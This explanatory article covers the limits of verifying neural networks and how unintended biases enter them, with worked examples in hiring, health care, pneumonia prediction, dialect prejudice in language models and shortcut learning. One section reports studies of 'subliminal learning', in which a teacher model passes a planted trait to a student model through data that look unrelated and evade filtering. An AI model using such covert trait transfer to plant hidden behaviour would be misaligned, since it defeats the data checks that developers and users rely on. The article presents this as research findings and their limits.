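# Hidden data biases and the limits of verifying neural networks in high-stakes uses

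## What does it mean that a neural network learns statistical rather than literal truths?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a row of instrument readings, into an output by doing arithmetic with a long list of stored numbers called weights. Programmers choose the layout of the arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a collection of examples called the training data. Neural networks read medical scans, flag fraudulent payments and write text, mostly jobs for which nobody has managed to write adequate instructions.

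In *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for managers published by Harvard Business Review in July 2017, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee named three risks of neural networks. First, a network may have hidden biases that come from its data and that no designer intended. If it learns whom to interview from human recruiters' past decisions, it may perpetuate their prejudices. Second, a network is hard to verify. Because it deals in "statistical truths rather than literal truths", it can be difficult or impossible to prove that it will work in all cases, especially in situations missing from the training data. Brynjolfsson and McAfee singled out nuclear power plants and life-or-death decisions as places where this matters. Third, when a network errs, as it almost inevitably will, people may have trouble working out what went wrong and correcting it. In reply to all three risks,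 they argued that a network should be compared with the best available alternative, often a fallible person, rather than with perfection.

A literal truth here is a claim that holds in every case it covers, like a rule written in a program. A statistical truth holds on average, or with some probability, over a distribution of cases. Training delivers only statistical truths because of what it minimises.

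### What training minimises

An artificial neuron, the smallest working part of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Layers of neurons feed one another, and the last layer produces the answer. $f_w(x)$ denotes the network's output on input $x$, where $w$ stands for all the weights. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) puts the number of weights in large networks at up to hundreds of millions, and the largest networks today have far more.

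Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is. A loss function $\ell$ supplies it: given the network's output and the correct answer (the label), it returns a number close to zero for a good output and a larger one for a bad output. Over $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the average training loss is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The procedure usually starts from random weights. It calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower $L$, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower $L$, and repeats this many thousands of times. Language models begin training the same way, with stretches of text as inputs and the next word as the label.

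A network's average loss only weakly constrains its output on any single example. Under the common logarithmic loss, an output that gives the right answer a probability of $q$ has a loss of $-\ln q$. If the network gives the right answer a probability of just 1% on one example out of 10,000, the loss on that example is 4.6, which adds 0.00046 to the average. Raising its confidence from 99% to 99.5% on all the other examples, where it was already right, lowers the average by about 0.005, roughly eleven times as much as completely fixing the one bad case would. The average also doesn't reflect how much harm the bad case could do, unless a designer deliberately gives that example more weight.

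An input that is not among the $x_i$ contributes no term to the sum, so two networks with the same training loss can give opposite answers to it. Networks often do well on new inputs anyway, which is why they are useful, but a low $L$ does not guarantee this.

Developers therefore use a held-out test, in which they keep back some labelled examples, train the network without them, and then count its errors on them. The training distribution, written $D$, is the mix of situations behind the training data, each with its frequency. If the held-out examples are independent draws from $D$, the share of errors among them is a fair estimate of the error rate on future draws from $D$. It may not be a fair estimate for a different mix. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell said machine learning should be used only where future cases resemble the training examples, because the algorithms generally work well only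 then. A difference between $D$ and the mix of future cases is called distribution shift, and the usual remedy is to retrain on newer data.

### The two kinds of claim in symbols

Let $X$ be a set of possible inputs and $P(x)$ some property, for example "the output on $x$ is correct". The literal claim is

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\; P(x) \text{ holds},$$

and the statistical claim is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[P(x) \text{ fails}\big] \le p.$$

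A single counterexample refutes the literal claim, but the statistical claim holds despite any number of counterexamples, so long as they are rare under $D$. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) points out that early methods for checking networks tested whether any input violates a property, although designers often claim only that the property holds with high probability.

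Following the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) calls a statement $(1-\varepsilon)$-valid if it holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a case drawn from $D$. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from examples.) Juba argues that learned rules cannot be expected to be valid in the traditional logical sense, because generalising from examples risks mistakes. Even when $\varepsilon = 0$, a statement may not hold for every $x$, because it can still fail in cases to which $D$ assigns no probability.

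The meaning of a statistical truth depends on what counts as a case. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026) uses the sentence "every squirrel is grey", which is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of the possible situations contain no squirrel of another colour. This differs from "90% of squirrels are grey", which counts squirrels rather than situations. Likewise, measuring a network's error rate per instrument record doesn't give its error rate per emergency.

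A conclusion that follows from literal truths is literally true, however long the chain of reasoning, but when people reason from statistical truths, the error allowances add up. Fifty learned rules, each 0.999-valid under the same distribution, guarantee only that a conclusion resting on all fifty is 0.95-valid. Juba shows that, in general, no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about $D$.

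### A pressure limit, written and learned

In a pressurised-water reactor, a vessel called the pressurizer keeps the cooling water under high pressure. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, the reactor shuts down automatically when at least two of four transmitters sense a pressure above 2,385 psig (pounds per square inch, measured relative to the atmosphere), and the operator cannot block the shutdown. Anyone who reads this rule knows what it requires for every possible set of four readings, including sets that no plant has ever produced. But the literal truth covers only the step from readings to decision, so the reader still doesn't know whether the transmitters are accurate, whether 2,385 psig is a low enough limit, or whether the shutdown equipment will work.

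Now suppose an engineer takes 10,000 records of instrument readings from such a plant, labels each one "shut down" or "keep running" by applying the rule, and trains a network on them. On another 10,000 records, held out from training, the network's label matches the rule's 99.9% of the time and differs on ten records.

If the held-out records are independent draws from $D$, that result implies with 95% confidence that the true rate of disagreement on such records is below about 0.2%. But it doesn't show where the disagreements fall, which is nearly all that matters in this plant. Normal pressure is 2,235 psig. Water sprays start to cool the steam at about 2,260, and a relief valve opens at 2,335, both to keep the pressure below the shutdown limit of 2,385. Ordinary records will therefore bunch well under that limit. If only ten of the held-out records lie above it, a network that never shuts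 the reactor down also scores 99.9%.

Even a network trained on many records from both sides of the limit might switch at 2,392 instead of 2,385. Or it might respond correctly at 2,400 but wrongly at 2,700, a pressure that appears in no record. The test score does not rule out either error.

This example also illustrates distribution shift. Operators can set the control system's target pressure anywhere between 1,700 and 2,500 psig. According to the NRC's manual, this does not change the shutdown thresholds, so the written rule keeps its meaning. But it does change the mix of readings the network receives, and the 99.9% figure applies only to the old mix.

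The plant records are imaginary, but Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) ran a similar experiment in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*. They generated 50,000 fictional applications for a welfare benefit, labelled them using a written rule with six conditions, and trained small networks on them. On held-out applications generated in the same way, the networks matched the rule about 99.8% of the time. They then built test cases that met every other condition, so that only the age condition (60 for women, 65 for men) decided the outcome. On these cases, the networks matched the rule between 60% and 65% of the time.

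The training data explain the gap, because most of the rejected applicants failed several conditions at once. A network could therefore usually reject them correctly without getting the age limit right. In the 1993 study by Trevor Bench-Capon that Steging and colleagues were replicating, four of the six conditions sufficed to classify 98.95% of the cases. Once the networks had learned those four, learning the rest could reduce the average loss only slightly. Steging and colleagues then retrained the networks on applications in which every rejected applicant failed exactly one condition. Agreement on the age cases rose to about 98.5% for the simplest network, with almost no decline in performance on the original test. These were tiny networks trained on invented data, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real system. The experimenters could also design these training data only because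 they already knew the rule.

That knowledge is usually missing. A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do, and verification means showing, by proof, testing or both, that the system meets it. The pressure limit can be specified in one line, and an engineer who has that line doesn't need a network. People use networks for tasks that they can't specify this way. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts Alan Turing's proof that his factorial program matched the mathematical definition with the task of recognising cats in images, for which no mathematical definition is available. For such a task, "the output is correct for every $x$" cannot be proved, because "correct" has no exact meaning. Some narrower properties can still be stated exactly. For instance, a specification for the shutdown network might require that raising all four pressure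 readings, with everything else unchanged, never turns "shut down" into "keep running".

### Two qualifications

Once training ends, a network's weights stay fixed and it is a deterministic program, which gives the same output each time it receives the same input. (Chatbots vary their answers largely because the software around the network adds randomness.) For any given set of readings, the shutdown network either follows the pressure rule or does not. "Statistical" describes how training selected the behaviour and what people know about it afterwards.

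Anyone can establish literal truths about a network by trying every possible input, if there are few enough. Steging and colleagues did this with a part of Dutch tort law that depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks with one or two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), trained on data that covered all the cases, got every one right. As the researchers point out, a lookup table would then do just as well. When they trained on only about 35% of the cases, accuracy over the full 1,024 stayed around 96% or higher. But in test cases where the only barrier to liability was that the damage could not be imputed to the person, the three-layer networks wrongly found a duty to pay 87.5% of the time.

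*AI and World Models* (2026) makes much stronger claims than the 2017 article. It says that no general property of a large network can be proved across a set of inputs, because an arbitrarily small change in the input might completely change the output, and it concludes that nobody can ever extrapolate with confidence from test cases to live use. The first claim is too strong. Suppose a single neuron computes $ap + b$ from a pressure $p$, with $a$ positive, and triggers a shutdown when the result exceeds zero. School algebra proves that if one pressure triggers a shutdown, every higher pressure does too. Such proofs are much harder for larger networks, but these networks are still fixed arithmetic, and mathematicians can bound what fixed arithmetic does over a stated set of inputs. The conclusion about test cases is also too broad, because a held-out test does support confident statements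 about average performance on further draws from $D$. The conclusion does hold for individual cases and for live use that departs from $D$.

A statistical component can help produce literal truths. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) describes a design in which one part proposes candidate proofs, using probabilities computed from past proofs, and a deductive verifier checks whether each candidate is a proof. A bad proposal wastes time, but the verifier rejects it. The design requires exact rules for checking candidates, so it would not work for tasks that lack them, such as recognizing a cat in a photograph.

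The comparison with "traditional systems built on explicit logic rules" also needs qualifying, because such systems have bugs and their makers rarely prove them correct. The pressure rule is a literal truth on paper, but the code that carries it out may contain a mistake. Four transmitters protect against one broken transmitter, but if the same faulty software processes all four signals, the fault can affect every channel at once. The NRC's *BTP 7-19* (2015), draft guidance for its reviewers, warns that software errors can defeat hardware redundancy in this way. *BTP 7-19* (2024), a later revision, has reviewers examine how the whole plant would respond to such a common-cause failure.

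The NRC's *Research Information Letter 1001* describes the limits of assurance for conventional digital systems. It reports the findings of ten specialists in safety-critical software, chosen after interviews with more than 30 people in seven countries. They found that, given the complexity of the digital safety systems applicants were proposing, claims of "complete certitude" about safety would not be credible, and that neither testing alone nor an audit of the development process alone could give adequate assurance. The letter recommends combining several kinds of evidence and adding independent protective measures where the remaining doubts could affect safety. The 2017 contrast is therefore too favorable to ordinary software if it suggests that explicit rules come with proof that they are correct. An engineer can, however, compare explicit rules with the specification line by line, and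 for a rule as short as the pressure limit, that comparison can cover every possible pressure reading.

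## How does bias enter a network when nobody intends it?

Nobody can read a trained network's weights the way an engineer can read a pressure limit and object to it. The network can therefore apply a pattern that its designers would have refused to write as a rule, without their knowledge. The hidden biases that Brynjolfsson and McAfee warned of arise this way, and they include systematic errors as well as unfairness.

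Training reduces a network's average loss, so the network can learn to use any feature that helps predict the labels, whether the connection reflects ability, illness, prejudice or a quirk of record-keeping. Some of the best-documented cases of unintended bias involve simpler statistical models, or commercial systems whose makers never published the details. These cases are still relevant to neural networks because the fault lay in the data or the choice of label, and any flexible method fitted to the same data can lower its loss by learning the same pattern.

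### Past decisions as labels

In 2014 Amazon began building programs that read job applicants' résumés and rated each applicant from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, drew on five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

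The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as writing various kinds of code, and more weight to verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring tool's ratings for technical jobs favoured men. Its programmers made the models treat the terms they had found as neutral, but the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and by the start of 2017 the company had disbanded the team. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

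This account relies on unnamed people and omits the type of model and the exact label. The label matters because a shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself teach a model to score women lower. If past recruiters had hired equally qualified women and men at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have helped to predict their decisions. The penalty suggests either that past recruiters had disfavored such résumés, the case Brynjolfsson and McAfee worried about, or that the models scored applicants by their resemblance to a mostly male group.

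### Why deleting the sensitive attribute does not work

The obvious remedy is to hide each applicant's sex from the network. Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, half of them women, and its recruiters interviewed 30% of the women and 60% of the men. An engineer deletes the sex column and trains a network to predict who got an interview. One of the remaining features is whether the résumé mentions a certain sports league. 90% of the women's résumés mention it, compared with 10% of the men's.

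| Résumé | Women | Men | Interviewed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the league | 450 | 50 | 165 of 500 (33%) |
| Does not mention it | 50 | 450 | 285 of 500 (57%) |

If nothing else in the résumé helps it predict, the network minimises its loss by scoring résumés that mention the league at 33% and the rest at 57%. The average score is then 35.4% for women and 54.6% for men, so about 19 points of the original 30-point gap remain after the deletion. If the firm then interviews everyone who scores above 50%, it invites 90% of the men and 10% of the women, which widens the gap to 80 points.

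The deletion is even less effective when there are more features, and Amazon's models used 50,000 terms. In this set-up, if the remaining features together identify an applicant's sex correctly with probability $a$, the share of the gap in average scores that remains is $(2a-1)^2$. That is 64% for $a = 0.9$ and 96% for $a = 0.99$.

Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss this remedy, known as fairness through unawareness, in their 2020 article *The long road to fairer algorithms*, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole algorithm that ignores ethnic origin but still uses the number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. They note that most data carry some trace of such bias, so researchers may have to choose between removing everything and keeping biased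 data. Deleting the sex column also prevents a firm from calculating the two averages above, so it can't see the gap that remains.

### A convenient label in place of the right one

Often nobody has recorded the quantity a designer wants to predict, so the designer trains the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for it. American health systems use commercial software of this kind to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program. They had its predictions, the data and objective behind them, and records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers can rarely get such information for a commercial product.

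The study covered about 100,000 yearly patient records. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its care programme and referred those above the 55th for further consideration. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured medical need, the two groups should have been about equally ill.

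Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients an algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. The algorithm predicted future health-care costs, and because of unequal access to care, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

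The researchers found the bias because they could check the score against the patients' illnesses, which the software had not been trained to predict. Comparing the predictions with actual costs would not have revealed the problem, because the cost predictions were accurate, according to slides on the study hosted by SCAN Health Plan, an American insurer. When the researchers replaced future cost as the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%. They kept the patients, input features and training process the same, which is good evidence that the label caused most of the gap.

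### An intervention missing from the records

Even an accurately recorded label can mislead if somebody acted to change the outcome. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

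Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, meaning an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, scored 0.77. But the researchers had also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, and one rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

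The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. In the data set that Caruana and colleagues used, none of the 46 features recorded this treatment. A model fitted to such data estimates

$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual hospital care}),$$

while a hospital deciding whom to send home needs

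$$\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home}).$$

Using the first number in place of the second would have sent home the people who most needed a bed.

Nobody saw the asthma pattern inside the neural networks, but the researchers reasoned that if the rule-based method had found it, the more accurate networks surely had too. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but the pattern was visible as a single negative weight that they could change.

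Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the project's patients with a model that is both flexible and readable. With $p$ as the probability of death, it has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ is a coloured map showing how two features act together. The whole model consists of 56 of these curves and maps. It scored 0.857 on a held-out test, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so on these data the readable model was no less accurate than the other methods in the comparison.

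The asthma picture showed the lower risk at once. Two others, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, showed a similar drop that the 1990s researchers had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but leave this for further investigation. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that the researchers now believe the old networks had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had found no such rules, so the readable rules had exposed only part of the problem. Even with the pictures, someone with medical knowledge had to recognize that the asthma result was absurd and ask how it came about.

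### Groups with few examples

The same pneumonia data are a simple example of thin coverage. The patients were aged 18 to 106, but most were between 60 and 90 and very few were 95 or older. The fitted curve for age rises steeply from the late sixties, levels off at about 90 and drops after 100, which would imply that reaching 100 protects people from pneumonia. To test the curve, Caruana and colleagues refitted the model 100 times on resampled data. Above the age of 90, the results varied so much that they were consistent with no drop. The researchers think the drop is probably an artefact, though they mention that people who live past 100 may be unusually hardy.

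A little arithmetic shows why small groups cause this trouble. If a group's true death rate is 30%, the rate observed among $n$ of its members has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n}},$$

which is about 1 percentage point for 2,000 patients and 10 points for 20 patients. With 20 patients, an observed rate of 15% or 45% would not be surprising. The error is random when the data are collected. Once training has fixed the weights, though, the network repeats the same error for every later patient in the group, so for them it is systematic.

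Small groups, like single bad cases, count for little in the average loss. According to a review of earlier work in Abdullah and Orji's *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), Rachael Tatman found in 2017 that speech recognition got significantly more words wrong for Scottish speakers, and she attributed this to a shortage of Scottish speech in the training data. Kusner and Loftus infer that face-detection software that struggles with Black faces probably learned mostly from pictures of white people. The shortage is a plausible explanation in both cases, but the surest check would be to add the missing examples, retrain and see whether the gap closes.

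### Prejudice in ordinary text

A language model's labels are the next words in its training text, so whatever writers tend to say about a group counts as correct during training. Developers know this and try to remove openly racist material. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested what bias remains when nobody mentions race.

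Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from the study of language in society, in which listeners judge the same content spoken in two dialects. One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. In a tweet about waking from bad dreams, for example, "cus they be feelin too real" became "because they feel too real". They put each text into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. Since both versions had the same meaning, any difference in an adjective's probability came from the dialect.

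Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These words were also among the top five stereotypes of African Americans that American participants chose in studies from 1933 and 1951. On average, the models' associations were more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. When the models were asked explicitly about African Americans, their answers were much more favourable.

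The dialect also changed the models' simulated decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. These results show that the associations can affect a model's decisions, but the percentages do not estimate the harm in any real setting, because no court works like this.

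Further experiments with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results. Larger models processed the dialect better, yet showed more of the covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones, did not clearly reduce this prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05. The average for the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

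They attribute the associations to web text that shows contempt for the dialect, including parodies of it, and to developers' filters and feedback data, which target only open racism. This explanation fits the results, but they did not trace the associations to particular training texts.

All of those models are now old. In 2026 Abdullah and Orji applied the method to ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and asked about housing: would the speaker make a good tenant, neighbour or roommate? They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and scored every adjective in each dialect $d$ by

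$$q_d = s_d - s_0,$$

where $s_d$ is the logarithm of the adjective's probability after the sentence in dialect $d$, adjusted for the adjective's length, and $s_0$ is the same quantity for the standard American sentence. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and overall Nigerian Pidgin fared worst.

By contrast, the models rated speakers of Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, above standard American speakers as tenants, but rated them lower as the relationship became closer. Because both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality and race, Abdullah and Orji conclude that a dialect's prestige matters separately from racial identity. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them. The study also measured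 word probabilities, not housing decisions. Still, it is good evidence that covert dialect bias persisted in the models of 2024.

### Training data that look unrelated to the trait

Developers increasingly train one language model on text produced by another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a "teacher" model can pass a trait to a "student" model trained on its output, even when that output seems unrelated to the trait.

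Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love cats, for instance, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 replies that contained only numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned the student, which means they took an already trained model and trained it further on these replies, without showing it the instruction about cats. They asked it about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Some students named the teacher's favourite far more often than before the fine-tuning.

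The effect can occur because a model uses the same weights for different tasks. An instruction to love cats slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces, and a student can learn to reproduce them by shifting its weights in a direction that also favours cats. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different biases choose different next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Leaving those positions out of the training loss weakens the transfer, as *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) recounts, but does not stop it. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers left out the first such token in every example, and the measured strength of the trait still rose from 1.1 with 10,000 examples to 7.1 with 60,000. When they trained on every token,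 it rose from 2.0 to 8.5.

There are important limits. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. Nief and colleagues found that it also depends on the method of fine-tuning. They used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ scales the correction, and the rank $r$ limits how complex the correction can be. One student, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning at rank 32, and 22.0% after fine-tuning at rank 256. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the weights directly, and they found none in Meta's Llama 3.1, even with LoRA.

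The wording of the surrounding instructions mattered just as much. The 50.4% figure came from testing the student with the same opening instruction used in fine-tuning ("You are Qwen…"). When the instruction named ChatGPT instead, the figure was 19.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and an unreliable channel. That seems right for the open models they studied, but it may not hold for OpenAI's models. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in those models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

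In these experiments, researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose, so it is still unknown whether a bias that nobody planted would pass between commercial models strongly enough to matter. But the results weaken one common safeguard, searching the training data for objectionable content. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) starts from a finding that biases can survive the removal of every explicit reference, and that none of the defences tested on the data reliably detects them. The paper's method compares the average meaning of suspect texts with that of clean ones and looks for the topic that best fits the difference. On a scale where 1 is perfect identification and 0 is no better than chance, it scored 0.83 when the researchers knew which teacher had produced the data and 0.46 when they did not.

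### Statistical bias and unfairness

"Bias" has two meanings in these cases. In statistics, a prediction $f(x)$ of a quantity $y$ is biased for a group $g$ if its errors do not average out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) - y \mid g\big] \neq 0.$$

This is a factual matter once someone has chosen $y$. Unfairness concerns how people ought to be treated, so judging it requires a moral or legal standard as well as data.

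A change of purpose can make the same prediction statistically biased. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes the pneumonia model as good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to asthmatics under the care they normally receive, but in need of repair before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. Likewise, the cost software could predict costs accurately while underestimating the needs of Black patients.

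In the hiring example, a network that predicts a 30% chance of an interview for women and 60% for men has no statistical bias as a forecast of the recruiters' decisions, but a firm that acts on the forecast discriminates. If an engineer makes the network predict 45% for everyone, it overestimates women's chances with the old recruiters by 15 points and underestimates men's by the same amount. Equal scores are still correct as a measure of qualifications, which is what the firm should have predicted, because the applicants were equally qualified. Accuracy and fairness conflict here because the label records the recruiters' decisions, and a label that measured qualifications would remove the conflict.

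Other conflicts persist when the label is correct. Suppose 80% of one group of loan applicants and 60% of another would repay, and a lender predicts perfectly who will and lends to exactly those people. Its predictions have no statistical bias. They also satisfy a standard called equality of opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, whatever their group. But they violate demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. Kusner and Loftus explain that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses a looser 80% rule for hiring, but the second group's approval rate, at 75% of the first's, would fall short of that too. To equalise the rates, the lender must refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

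Kusner and Loftus point out that equality of opportunity can also perpetuate an earlier injustice. Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay a loan, so a lender that predicts repayment correctly can carry that disadvantage into its decisions. Correcting for this means deciding how far to depart from the most accurate forecast, and repayment records alone aren't enough to decide that.

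## Why can a biased network pass its tests?

A held-out test catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it misses most of the biases described above because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. A feature that predicts the label in one set therefore predicts it in the other, even if it would not do so anywhere else. A feature that works in the training data but has no lasting connection with the right answer is called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many known failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, reliance on shortcuts.

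### Two hospitals and a marker

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply chest X-rays from 500 patients. Pneumonia is present in 90% of A's patients and 10% of B's, and each hospital's technicians place their own style of marker in the corner of the image. A network that reads only the marker calls all of A's patients ill and all of B's healthy. It is right about 450 patients at each hospital, or 90%, and it scores 90% again on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals. If a third hospital uses markers like A's but only 30% of its patients have pneumonia, the network calls all of them ill and is right about only 30%.

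Training can favour the marker even when the network can read lungs. Suppose a shadow on the lungs gives the right answer for 85% of patients at every hospital. Under the logarithmic loss, a network that uses only the shadow has an average loss of about 0.42, and one that uses only the marker has 0.33. The best possible network uses both and has a loss of 0.22. But when the two features disagree, this network follows the marker. It still gives a patient from hospital A with clear lungs a 61% probability of pneumonia. With a cut-off at 50%, it therefore gives the same yes-or-no answers as the marker-only network and also scores 30% at the third hospital. The shadow-only network would score 85% there, but a developer who picks the network with the best held-out score would reject it.

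The order in which networks learn things makes this worse. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), summarising earlier research, notes that networks tend to learn easier features in place of the ones that make an object what it is, which researchers call simplicity bias. This happens partly because each training example pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between the network's output and the label. Before the network has learned anything, it gives every patient a probability of 0.5, so every gap is 0.5. Once it has learned the marker, the gap is 0.1 for 900 of the images and 0.9 for the other 100, an average of 0.18. The push towards learning the shadow has fallen by almost two-thirds. Developers often stop training when the score on held-back data stops improving, and a feature that is slow to learn may still be weak at that point.

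### Average and worst-group accuracy

The 90% score hides a complete failure, which appears once someone splits the test by both hospital and diagnosis.

| Group | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 450 | 450 (100%) |
| Hospital A, healthy | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| Hospital B, healthy | 450 | 450 (100%) |

Splitting by hospital alone would not help, since the network scores 90% at each. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column:

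$$\min_{g}\; \frac{\text{correct answers in group } g}{\text{images in group } g}.$$

Here it is 0%, against an average of 90%.

Waterbirds is a standard image set for studying this gap. Its waterbirds mostly appear against water. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical error, in which a network labels a landbird as a waterbird because of the water behind it. If 95% of the birds in a test have the matching background, a network that uses only the background scores 95% overall and 0% on landbirds over water. A network that also uses the bird's shape will score somewhere between those two figures on landbirds over water.

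Worst-group accuracy can only be measured if someone names the groups first. The researchers who built Waterbirds knew to group images by background because they had chosen the backgrounds. A hospital that has never thought about the markers in its images has no reason to split its test data by them.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found much the same pattern in real X-rays. They gathered 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

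A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the patients without pneumonia in the held-out test, but only 23% in Indiana.

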